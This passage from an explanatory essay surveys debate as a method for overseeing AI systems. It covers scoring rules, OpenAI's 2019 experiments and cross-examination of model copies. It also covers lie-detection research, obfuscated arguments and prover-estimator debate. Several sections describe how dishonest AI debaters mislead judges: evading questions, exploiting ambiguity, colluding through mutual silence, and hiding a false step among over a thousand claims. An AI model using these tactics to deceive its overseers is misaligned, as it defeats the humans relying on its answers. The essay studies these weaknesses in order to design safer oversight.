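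This defence works for training but much less well for a single debate that somebody has to rely on, because the verdict goes to Bali even though a better answer came up during the discussion. The rule also treats an honest debater who discovers a mistake halfway through the same as one who was bluffing. If Alice realises that Alaska is a bad idea, she can only win by continuing to defend it. The Nyāya rule against shifting the reason has the same problem, and the justification for both rules depends on the debater having had a fair chance to prepare.

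Silence has two different meanings in the proposal. In the game with the hidden photograph, each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice claims that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it is not, he can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, the judge may treat his silence as an admission that Alice is right, because exposing a lie would have been easy and decisive.

When a debater makes several arguments, however, the judge should not treat silence about most of them as a concession. Competitive debating penalises speakers for leaving any opposing argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues want one exposed flaw to be enough to lose the debate, since otherwise a debater could win by making more arguments than his opponent has time to answer. They expect judges to find this difficult, because if Bob makes a moving argument and a weak one, the judge may go on believing the moving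 one even after Alice shows that the weak one is misleading.

The rule also needs an exception for arguments built from many pieces of weak evidence, because a flaw in one piece does not refute the whole argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the speaker had overstated their confidence in it.

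Saying "I don't know" is also a concession, and they want judges to reward it if the debater can show that ignorance is justified. Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. The reward cannot be too large, or the best strategy for every question would be to argue that nobody can know the answer.

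### Making a concession cheaper than a false rebuttal

A debater who loses everything by conceding has no reason to concede. Even a very poor reply gives him some chance of winning. Demski (2020), in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, proposed to change this by scoring each turn separately. One system makes a proposal, and the two sides then take turns. After each turn the debate may stop at random. If it continues, the next speaker either rebuts the last statement or concedes. The judge evaluates each new statement as if nobody were going to refute it, and awards points as follows:

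- +1 to a debater whose rebuttal convinces her
- −2 to the debater whose statement it rebuts
- 0 to a debater who concedes or says something unconvincing

In Demski's example, a person who has found $100 asks how to spend it. The first system suggests a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office. The judge is convinced, so the second system gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. The first gains 1, the second loses 2, and the second then concedes. Each system finishes with −1. Conceding does not lower the second system's score, and because earlier points stay on the record, neither system can reverse its earlier loss by arguing further.

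The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the debate may stop before anyone exposes a lie. Let *s* be the probability that it stops immediately after a false rebuttal, and suppose that otherwise the opponent always refutes it. The liar gains 1 for certain and loses 2 with probability 1 − *s*, so the false rebuttal is worth

1 − 2(1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1.

This is negative if *s* is below one half, so the debater should concede instead. If he lost only 1 point, the false rebuttal would be worth 1 − (1 − *s*) = *s*, which is positive whenever the debate has any chance of stopping.

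| Chance that the debate stops | Value of a false rebuttal, loss of 2 | Value of a false rebuttal, loss of 1 | Value of conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.5 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 75% | +0.5 | +0.75 | 0 |

These figures assume that a lie always meets a convincing refutation and that the truth never meets a convincing false one. Neither is realistic. Let *r* be the chance that a false rebuttal, if the debate continues, meets a refutation that convinces the judge. Let *d* be the chance that a true rebuttal meets a false refutation that convinces her. If being rebutted costs *L* points, then, ignoring any later turns:

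- a false rebuttal loses points on average if *L* is greater than 1/((1 − *s*)*r*)
- a true rebuttal gains points on average if *L* is less than 1/((1 − *s*)*d*)

With *s* = 10%, *r* = 80% and *d* = 30%, any loss between about 1.4 and 3.7 points deters lies without deterring honest criticism, so Demski's 2 is a good choice. If *r* falls to 50%, a loss of 2 is too small to deter lying. If *d* rises to 60%, a loss of 2 is too large, and an honest debater who notices a fault does better to say nothing. When *r* and *d* are equal, no penalty works. The scoring rule therefore still depends on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than lying. Using what he called "sketchy math", Demski similarly concluded that lying should be more than twice as hard as telling the truth for these scores to favour honesty.

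### The temptation to spare an opponent

Irving's game is zero-sum, so one debater gains whatever the other loses. Demski's game is not zero-sum, because every successful rebuttal gives one debater 1 point and takes 2 from the other. If each debater successfully rebuts the other twice, both finish with −2, whereas both finish with 0 if neither criticises the other.

Vojtěch Kovařík, one of the researchers who modelled "debate error", had already warned against scores of this kind in an argument Demski quotes. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw in his opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise his chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. He will point it out if confusion leads to a draw, but he may do better to keep quiet if both debaters lose whenever the judge is confused. More generally, when the debaters'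 total reward can rise or fall, they have to weigh exposing each other's flaws against protecting that total. Kovařík suggests testing any proposed rule by imagining that the debaters are greedy and extremely clever people.

Demski accepted that this applies to his game if the judge is easily misled. When a convincing rebuttal is always available, true or not, the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain a little by hurting the other a lot, and both do better if neither does so. A debater who doubts his opponent's honesty may also concede a sound point to avoid further losses.

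The problem shrinks if the loss is only slightly larger than the gain, but it never disappears. Even against an opponent who always refutes lies, a false rebuttal loses points on average only if the loss exceeds the gain, because the debate may stop before the opponent replies. Under this scoring method, any rule that makes lying unprofitable therefore also makes mutual silence profitable.

Silence is also hard to interpret. If both systems are honest and competent, the second will concede at once because the first has given a good answer. It will also concede at once if the two are choosing not to challenge each other, so the judge sees the same short debate in both cases. Short debates also give the systems little practice in refuting lies, so they may be unprepared when one appears. A rule can require a debater to either cede a claim or challenge it, as OpenAI did in later experiments,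 but a debater who doesn't want to challenge his opponent can still cede. Some experiments forbid concessions, so the debater with the wrong answer must keep defending it.

### Demski's change of mind

After a discussion with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, Demski added a note to his post calling his analysis "pretty weird". He had wanted scores that were not zero-sum because, under ordinary scoring, a dishonest debater would go on arguing forever. But if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell an honest debate from a dishonest one, and better scoring won't help. If convincing false replies eventually run out, and the debate is long enough, the honest debater gets the last word and wins even under ordinary scoring.

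Shah proposed assuming that they do run out. Demski preferred to assume only that systems find them harder to discover during training, but conceded that he had not given much of an argument for his scores. His arithmetic is still correct for a debate that is scored turn by turn and may stop before anyone has exposed the last lie, but he had not shown that a debate should be scored that way.

Another of Demski's arguments does not depend on dishonest debaters always having a reply. If researchers could detect lying inside an AI system, they would want to penalise it during training. Demski thought this could stall a zero-sum debate, where one side is supposed to defend a plausible falsehood, whereas in his game both sides can be honest and the weaker one can resign. The difference is smaller than he suggested, because Irving and colleagues let both systems give the same answer. But it remains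 wherever the rules assign the two sides opposite answers. One debater then has to argue for something false, and a penalty for saying things they do not believe makes them lose because of the side they were assigned.

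## Exposing a falsehood by questioning

A penalty for falsehood applies only to statements definite enough to disprove. Suppose Ana had said only that the ferry left "in good time", which no one could disprove from a log. Ben could ask her whether it had left the quay by 9:20, when the coastguard sent the warning. If she says yes, he can disprove her answer with the harbour log, which records a 9:40 departure. If she says no, she has conceded that the ferry sailed after the warning.

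Questioning can expose a falsehood only if Ana has to answer and can't later change what she says she meant. It is also useful only if the same questions wouldn't discredit an honest speaker, and studies of witnesses give some reason to think they might.

### Leading a speaker into a contradiction

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks what piety is, and Euthyphro answers that it is whatever the gods love. Socrates gets him to agree that the gods quarrel, so some of them love what others hate. The same act would then be both pious and impious. Socrates reaches this contradiction using only what Euthyphro has granted.

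Hamblin's and Mackenzie's dialogue games concentrate on asking a speaker for reasons. In *On the formalization Socratic dialogue*, Caminada sketched a move, written "but then", that instead confronts the speaker with the consequences of his claim. In Caminada's example, a man claims that there will be a lasting tax cut next year. His opponent asks whether a tax cut would produce a budget deficit, and he agrees that it would. She asks whether a deficit would bring a fine from the European Union, and he agrees again. She then asks whether the fine would leave too little money for a lasting tax cut. If he agrees to that too, he has contradicted his original claim.

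When a speaker answers "why?", he works backwards from his claim to statements that both sides accept. An opponent who says "but then" works forwards from the claim, hoping to reach something absurd. She need not believe any of the steps. In Caminada's analysis, she is committed only to the view that the speaker is committed to them.

The speaker can escape by challenging a step. In another version of the dialogue, the man replies that a deficit need not lead to a fine, because France and Germany have deficits too and the EU is unlikely to enforce a rule against their interests. Mackenzie's demand for resolution does not allow this reply, since it covers only what follows by strict logic, but Caminada's steps may be rules that normally hold and have exceptions.

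The move also shifts the burden of proof, since the speaker has to argue against the step or accept it. Caminada defends this for principles that both sides already share, as two lawyers share the law of their country. Extending it to principles they don't share would be risky in a contest, because a questioner could confidently assert a doubtful rule, and an honest speaker who couldn't think of the exception in time would have to accept the result.

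### Why free debate failed

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments that their team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. People played the part of AI systems that know more than their judge. One debater defended the correct answer honestly throughout, and the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes with the debate. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have an obvious, systematic advantage, which would also be quicker to check than a small statistical difference.

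Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.) The team had to discard several questions because, while preparing the dishonest side, they realised that the question was underspecified and there was a reasonable case for another answer.

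At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, in statements of up to 350 characters. Workers hired online judged the transcripts but tended to rush. The team then brought in clever, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable.

One reason questioning sometimes failed to expose a falsehood was that dishonest debaters evaded the questions. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to know what "varying" meant and asked a question of his own. Judges lost track of which questions still needed an answer. A dishonest debater could also be the first to propose a way of breaking the problem down, choose a misleading one, and then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer.

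Stricter formats reduced the evasion, but dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguity. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement need not, so the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water rise, but there is no increase. The debater could use the first meaning to defend the premise and the second to defend the inference.

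The honest debater could not reliably explain the trick in the little space he had. The judge also could not simply rule against ambiguous debaters, because honest debaters also write ambiguous things when they have to describe an unfamiliar idea in a sentence or two.

### The rules that followed

The team's new rules divided the debate into rounds:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other an objection to it. At the same time, each writes an argument with two to four supporting claims, using at most 250 characters in all.
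2. Each then writes objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters.
3. Each debater cedes or challenges every objection to his own argument. If he cedes one, it becomes part of his argument. If he challenges one, he accepts that the whole debate may turn on it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The team let the dishonest debater choose which, to make the test harder.
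5. When the debaters reach the limit on rounds, or no challenged objection is left, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the debate.

When the debaters write simultaneously, neither can impose their own framework before the other has spoken. The judge assumes at least one debater is completely honest, so a debater she catches lying loses.

The choice to cede or challenge makes an objection harder to ignore, but a ceded objection is not always sound. The judge had instructions to assume that she would probably have accepted any ceded objection, an assumption Barnes and her colleagues were fairly sure was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a higher chance of success. The honest debater should challenge an objection only if that gives him a better chance of winning than ceding it, so he may cede a false objection that does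 him little harm.

The fourth rule would also let a losing debater steer the debate towards something trivial and hope for a draw. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes described a remedy in which the debater who chooses the objection loses a small part of his score. An honest debater who follows a real mistake to the end regains those points by winning, while a dishonest one keeps losing points because there is no mistake to find.

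### Questioning a copy of the opponent

To deal with ambiguity, Barnes first considered making each debater list in advance every claim they might need. This was unworkable because the list would have to cover every line of attack. Chelsea Voss then suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

Under the resulting rule, a debater may cross-examine instead of making an argument. He asks a question about something his opponent wrote earlier, and the question goes to a copy of the opponent as he was immediately after writing that statement. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters, and the questioner can show the exchange to the judge. The judge doesn't see most of the questioning, so it takes little of her time. A developer can make such a copy of an AI system by saving it and restarting it from an earlier point, which is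 impossible with a person.

Barnes and her colleagues illustrate the rule with a dispute over how many prime numbers there are up to 20:

1. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine. The honest debater objects that there are eight, which is correct (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19).
2. To support his total, the dishonest debater claims that five of them are no greater than 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four.
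3. The dishonest debater now counts three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".
4. The honest debater asks a copy of him what "between 5 and 10" means. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10.
5. Only 7 fits this description. The honest debater objects that there is one such prime, and the judge can check this for herself.

The copy could have answered that "between" includes 5. There would then be two primes, 5 and 7, but the dishonest debater would have counted 5 twice. The honest debater would have accepted both counts and attacked the addition. Without the copy, the dishonest debater could have waited to see whether his opponent attacked the count or the addition, then chosen the meaning that protected the step under attack. The copy has to choose a meaning without knowing which step will be attacked.

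If a dishonest debater's copies all give the same meaning, his opponent can attack whichever part of the argument that meaning makes false. If they give different meanings, his opponent can show the judge two conflicting answers. If he refuses to answer, his opponent can quote the refusal when the debater later tries to rely on the statement. Barnes and her colleagues thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

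The honest debater also needs to predict what the copies will say, to know which part to attack. The plan was for both debaters to be instances of one AI system with access to the same internal computations. Two people, or two systems from different companies, would not be able to predict each other this well.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents questioning as a remedy for "path-dependent lying", in which a debater calls a statement true in one line of argument but would call it false in another. The opponent erases the debater's memory of the debate and asks whether the statement is true. The answer goes back into the debate, and the debater receives a penalty for contradicting it.

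Barnes and her colleagues write that the rule seemed to help in several practical examples, but that their debates still had many easily found failures. Their 2019 experiments do not show that the rule achieves 90% accuracy.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

The theoretical case for questioning copies is stronger. Irving and his co-authors had shown that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can get the right answer to any problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may need a very long time. Cross-examination extends the result to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer could check in exponential time, even if a solution would be far too long for anyone to read. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE and is probably much larger.

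A computation with about a billion steps illustrates what the copies add. The dishonest debater makes a false claim about how it ends and describes the computer's memory at the beginning, halfway through and at the end. At least one half must contain a mistake, so the honest debater challenges a half that does. The dishonest debater then describes the memory at the midpoint of that half, and they continue. After about 30 halvings, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

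This works only if the debaters can write down the contents of the memory. If the memory is too large for the judge to read, the dishonest debater can give only a vague description of each midpoint. He can then reinterpret that description to make whichever half his opponent challenges look correct.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy for any single entry in the memory at any step. If the copies answer consistently, it is as if the dishonest debater had written out the whole record before the debate began. The honest debater can then look for the faulty step as before. When they reach it, the dishonest debater may try to change an entry to make the step look correct. The honest debater then asks copies from the start of the debate about that entry several times and shows the judge an answer that conflicts with the change.

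*Weak HCH accesses EXP* compares several proposals for supervising AI and lists only debate with cross-examination under NEXP. An earlier version of the comparison, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, notes that the proofs behind these classifications give only lower bounds, so a method might handle harder problems than its proof shows. The proofs also assume perfect play. As Barnes told Filan, real AI systems cannot solve every problem in NEXP, so the result matters only for questions whose answers the debaters have found. Even then, a dishonest debater may offer an argument too long for either side to find the mistake in it, and questioning copies of the debater doesn't help with that.

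### How honest debaters get caught

The rules let a debater ask the same question roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. Repeating a question is useful because it reveals when a liar's copies disagree, but an honest debater's copies sometimes disagree too.

Suppose each copy has the same chance *d* of contradicting what the debater normally says, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten copies contradicts him is then 1 − (1 − *d*)^10. If an honest debater's copies give his usual answer 95% of the time, this chance is 40%. The last column of the table shows the alternative of giving the judge all ten answers and counting a contradiction only if three or more conflict with the debater's usual one.

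| Chance that one copy contradicts the debater | At least one of ten does | At least three of ten do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% |
| 30% | 97% | 62% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 95% |

Showing every answer would therefore protect most honest debaters and still expose a liar who switches freely between two meanings. A liar whose copies agree 90% of the time would usually escape, but he would in effect have settled on one meaning, which his opponent can attack directly. The calculation is too optimistic if the copies often make the same mistakes, for example because the question is confusing. The judge also has to recognise when two answers differ only in wording, such as "dog" and "canine".

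Barnes and her colleagues suggested that human debaters replay the debate from the earlier point whenever an answer surprises the questioner. This requires good faith on both sides. They also outlined, but had not tested, a version for teams of two. If Ben thinks Ana has changed her meaning, he can challenge her answer. Ana's partner, who has been out of the room, reads the debate only up to the original statement and answers the same question. Ben's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from Ana's partner. Ben's team wins if he guesses correctly.

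A reader pointed out in the comments that a team with less than a 50% chance of winning should issue a challenge at once, because a blind guess is right half the time. A second reader thought this flaw fatal and suggested asking yes-or-no questions and awarding the win to the challenger whenever the partners' answers differ. The same reader saw that a challenger could then trap an honest team by asking something so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that the partners would probably answer differently. A reply noted that partners could also agree always to answer yes. A rule-maker could reduce the danger of obscure questions by requiring the questioner to show how the answer affects the dispute.

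Training AI systems this way is also difficult because a dishonest debater wants all his copies to give the same answer without his opponent being able to predict it. Barnes and her colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but cannot confer in secret. They thought the game has no stable solution, so training might keep cycling between strategies. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists cross-examination among several debate methods that are all inadequate in some way. One open problem it describes is how to combine cross-examination with a newer method designed for arguments too long to check.

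### Truthful witnesses under cross-examination

Wigmore, who dismissed the maxim "false in one thing, false in everything", called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Legal Cross-Examination*, argue that its main goal is what philosophers call higher-order defeat. The lawyer gives the court reason to distrust the witness's testimony without having to prove it false. If the questions make a truthful witness change her answers, the lawyer achieves this goal and the court is misled.

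*Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews experiments that measure this danger. In 2003, Zajac and Hayne took children aged five and six on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked them what they remembered, then asked four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, a second interviewer tried to talk each child out of all four answers, right or wrong. She used leading and confusing questions modelled on court transcripts, and told the children why she didn't believe them. For example, she said that someone must have told the child to say he had tried on handcuffs.

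Eighty-five percent of the children changed at least one answer, and 33% changed all four. They were as likely to abandon a correct answer as a wrong one. Their final accuracy was no better than chance, even among those who had originally answered every question correctly.

Children aged nine and ten did better, and changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but they still changed 43% of their right answers. When most of a witness's answers are correct, the loss outweighs any benefit. Even if the questioning had corrected every error, a child who started with nine right answers out of ten would have ended with about six.

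Cross-examination can make adults' testimony less accurate too. For *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011), Valentine and Maras showed people a film of a crime and recorded their accounts. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined them after being told that changes to their evidence on four points would help his client. Of the witnesses, 73% changed at least one of the four answers, and 14% changed three. They changed both right and wrong answers, and their accuracy fell by 26%.

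The witnesses in these experiments were trying to tell the truth, so the results don't show that cross-examination fails to expose liars. Cross-examination can also correct mistakes. In a small study that Zajac and her co-authors describe, experienced trial lawyers questioned 12 young children, some of whom had acquired false memories from suggestive interviews. Many of the children with false memories became more accurate, although the overall improvement was not statistically significant. The event in each of these experiments was also harmless or shown on film, and real trials differ in stress and stakes. Even so, in one set of sexual abuse trials, 75% of the children changed part of their testimony under cross-examination.

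The harm seems to come mainly from how lawyers ask questions. When researchers simply asked some children the original questions again, accuracy also fell, but cross-examination reduced it several times as much. In another experiment, a new interviewer asked the children the original questions again a week after cross-examination. Their accuracy returned to its earlier level, so they had given in to pressure but still remembered what had happened. A judge could therefore have a neutral person repeat the question in plain words before counting a changed answer against the speaker.

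### Cross-examining language models

Researchers who question a language model have to ask something that could expose a contradiction. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that writes such questions automatically. In one example, a model reads about a charity dinner where a Jewish guest donates items for auction and a Sikh guest hands out flyers. Asked who is giving, the model explains that the Jewish guest is giving items and the Sikh guest is giving information, but then chooses only the Sikh guest. The program breaks the story and the explanation into short statements, looks for connected statements, and turns them into yes-or-no questions. Here it asks whether donating items implies giving them, and it records the answer that would be consistent with the explanation.

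Human raters gave the top score to 45% of the best version's attempts, compared with 38% for a language model writing questions without the extra steps. The top score meant that the question could reveal a contradiction and the expected answer was correct. Another 30% of the best version's attempts produced no usable question or no expected answer, and the remaining quarter produced bad questions that looked usable. A debate that punished every unexpected answer would therefore punish some models for the questioner's mistakes. The test was small, with 20 starting questions, and measured the quality of the questions, not how many falsehoods they exposed. Villa and colleagues add that a model can be perfectly consistent while giving a false account of how it reached its answer.

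*Did you lie?* (2026) tests a method of detecting lies that doesn't need a contradiction. The researchers ask a model whether it lied in its last message and make it answer yes or no. They ignore the answer and use a small classifier to read the model's internal activity at that moment. The median balanced accuracy across the models was 82%, which is the average of the share of lies the classifier catches and the share of honest statements it clears. Asking whether the model had been honest, or whether its answer was truthful, gave 79%. A judge could use a classifier like this to choose which statements to examine, but at this level of accuracy it would make far too many errors to decide a debate.

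Questioning can also miss a falsehood spread thinly over many answers. Holland and colleagues, who showed how a debater can pass hidden information to a judge through accurate-looking reports, studied a debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities, each of which can be slightly biased without being wrong enough for the opponent to win a challenge. They let the cross-examiner compare the reports over a moving window of rounds and object to a persistent bias. This limits how much the debater can bias the reports, but gives the judge more to check.

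## Narrowing the dispute to a claim the judge can check

Questions can force Ana to say exactly what she means, but the judge still has to find out whether it is true. The judge can check one entry in a harbour log, but not an argument with hundreds of steps, especially if she lacks the training to follow them. Several protocols for debate between AI systems therefore make the debaters narrow the dispute to one small claim, and the judge checks only that.

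### Splitting a claim into parts

The basic method is recursive, meaning that the debaters keep applying the same step to its own result:

1. One debater makes a claim and splits it into parts that would together establish it.
2. The opponent picks a part that he thinks is false.
3. The debater splits that part in the same way, and the opponent picks again.
4. When a part is simple enough, the judge checks it. The debater wins if it is true, and the opponent wins if it is false.

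In the ferry debate, Ben could split his claim into two parts: the warning went out at 9:20, and the ferry left at 9:40. If Ana disputes the departure time, Ben can say that the harbour log records 9:40 and that the harbourmaster writes down each departure as it happens. If she then disputes what the log records, the judge can settle the debate in Ben's favour by reading one line of it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a library of existing code. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use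 differs from it. The judge now only needs to look up which version is in use.

The method works for the same reason as repeatedly halving a long computation. A false claim has at least one false part, so an opponent who can always identify one can keep the dispute on a false claim until the judge checks it. A debater with a true claim can split it into true parts each time, so it doesn't matter which one the opponent picks. If each claim has ten parts and the debaters split three times, the judge checks only one of the 1,000 resulting claims.

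### When nobody can find the flaw

An opponent may know that a claim is false without knowing which part is false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest debaters could exploit this even under its rules for rounds and cross-examination. The dishonest debater gives an obfuscated argument, a long one with a few flawed steps that neither side can find. The honest debater can only reply that there is a flaw somewhere but that any particular step is probably correct.

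Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can split his claim into two parts, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. At least one part is false. An opponent who could reliably tell which part to attack could find the factors, and RSA encryption is secure only if factoring such numbers is too hard.

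Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test, so failing to find a factor proves little. They were more worried about the physics puzzles from their experiments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every puzzle they were studying, and they saw no way for a judge to tell these arguments from honest ones.

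They also gave a recipe in formal logic for a debater who has to defend a false claim, F. He chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A then F". In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. So exactly one of his two claims is false, but neither side knows which.

He then supports each of these claims with two more. To support a claim C, he chooses another uncertain statement B and makes these claims:

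- if B, then C
- if "if B, then C" is true, then C

If C is true, both are true. If C is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. Each round therefore doubles the number of claims without adding a falsehood. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and one of them is false. A judge who checked 100 at random would have about a 10% chance of finding it.

A lie penalty is of little use here because, although the debater's answer is a lie, he can be 99.9% sure that each claim the judge might check is true.

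The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every argument the opponent says has a hidden flaw, because a dishonest opponent can say this about a sound argument. Honest arguments can also be long, because an expert may see the answer quickly from experience but has to spell out every step for a judge who lacks it. When Barnes and Christiano began to draw honest arguments for two of the physics questions, they had about 30 claims in each before they were halfway through. To favour the honest debater on the final claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

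Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument to force a draw in protocols where a debater loses for failing to find a flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, when debaters have limited computing power, we can trust an argument only if random checking would find a flaw in it whenever its conclusion was false. This is possible if the argument is small, or so robust that only many flaws could make its conclusion false.

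### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) requires debaters to write out every step of an argument so that they can't hide a flaw. The opponent reads the whole argument and picks one step for the judge to check. If an AI system drafts a long contract, for example, a second system can read all of it and show the judge one bad passage. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because neither the honest debater nor the judge needs much more computing power than the task requires, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited power.

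This defeats obfuscation because the opponent can check each step. The liar in the RSA example would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which he can't do. But the protocol also excludes true claims whose full justification is too long to write down, which recursive splitting was meant to handle.

If everyone would judge each step the same way, the honest side always wins. But people often disagree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose an AI system is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude studies with clear flaws. For one study, it states a 75% probability that a person would find such a flaw. If the opponent disputes this, the judge asks many people whether they find one. The system loses if the share who do differs from 75% by at least 1/(4*d*).

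If the opponent doesn't dispute the estimate, the two sides draw an answer at random with the stated probability and continue. Each side contributes a random number between 0 and 1, and they keep only the part of the sum after the decimal point, so neither side can control the draw alone.

The protocol sets *d* to 150*K*, rounded up, where *K* bounds how sensitive the final result is to small errors. If no judgement's probability changes by more than some small amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than *K* times that amount. *K* is low when the result is an average of many yes-or-no answers, and high when the result depends on whether the number of yes answers is even, because changing one answer then reverses it.

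This stops a dishonest debater from winning by shifting every estimate slightly. If each estimate is within 1/*d* of the correct value, the final probability can move by at most *K*/*d*, which is no more than 1/150.

A narrow margin is expensive to check. The judge takes 192*d*² × ln 100 samples, where ln is the natural logarithm:

| *K* | *d* | Error that loses the debate | Human judgements needed |
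|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.17 percentage points | About 20 million |
| 10 | 1,500 | 0.017 percentage points | About 2 billion |

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call the amount of human judgement constant, meaning that it does not grow with the length of the argument. They chose these numbers to make a proof work, and their computer-checked version uses different ones. Still, a survey of 1,000 people typically has a margin of error of two or three percentage points, so a practical version would need a much looser rule.

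The honest side wins at least 60% of these debates, and taking the majority result of repeated debates raises that figure. An honest opponent challenges an estimate only if it differs from his own by at least 1/(2*d*), twice the judge's margin, so his challenges rarely fail.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

The 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues returns to splitting, but the opponent no longer has to find the false part. He only says how likely each part is to be true, and the debater who made the argument has to show that he is wrong. Call the debater Alice and the opponent Bob. The protocol, called prover-estimator debate, works as follows:

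1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into parts. Bob assigns a probability to each combination of true and false parts.
4. Alice gains points if these new probabilities imply a change in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they imply the opposite.
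5. She picks one part, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. At the last level, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob can say that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He then gives each part a 90% probability of being true and the whole claim a probability of zero. If Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, before any scaling. Her expected gain is zero, so the obfuscated argument doesn't help her.

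A dishonest Bob can also use the same probabilities against a true claim that needs all ten parts. He is completely wrong about the claim but wrong by only 10 percentage points about each part. Even if Alice knows that every part is true, she may be able to expose only this small error.

The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. An argument that needs all ten of its parts to be right has a *ρ* of 10, since a 10% chance of error in each part can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. The possible points grow by a factor of *ρ* at each level, so Alice can recover her earlier losses when Bob's error is finally exposed.

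If Alice always answers correctly and uses stable splits, she averages at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) points no matter what Bob does, where *d* is now the number of levels. If she answers correctly only 80% of the time, a good enough Bob can limit her to about 80% of that. Training her to score as many points as possible should therefore push her towards correct answers.

If a debater has no stable way to split a true claim, she loses. Buhl and colleagues describe this as the protocol returning no answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Mathematical proofs are difficult for this approach because one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematics and using debate for claims that rest on less exact evidence.

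The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him using the correct answers, so it doesn't provide a way to train him. The bound on his computing power grows about eightfold with each extra part in a split, so each split must have few parts. The first version of the theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the mistake.

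### Rejecting arguments that a few errors would overturn

Two of those three researchers, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, led the design of a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). Alice must say which parts of her argument are true and which are false. Bob can win immediately by showing that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of these answers. Otherwise, he picks a part at random and the debate continues on that part.

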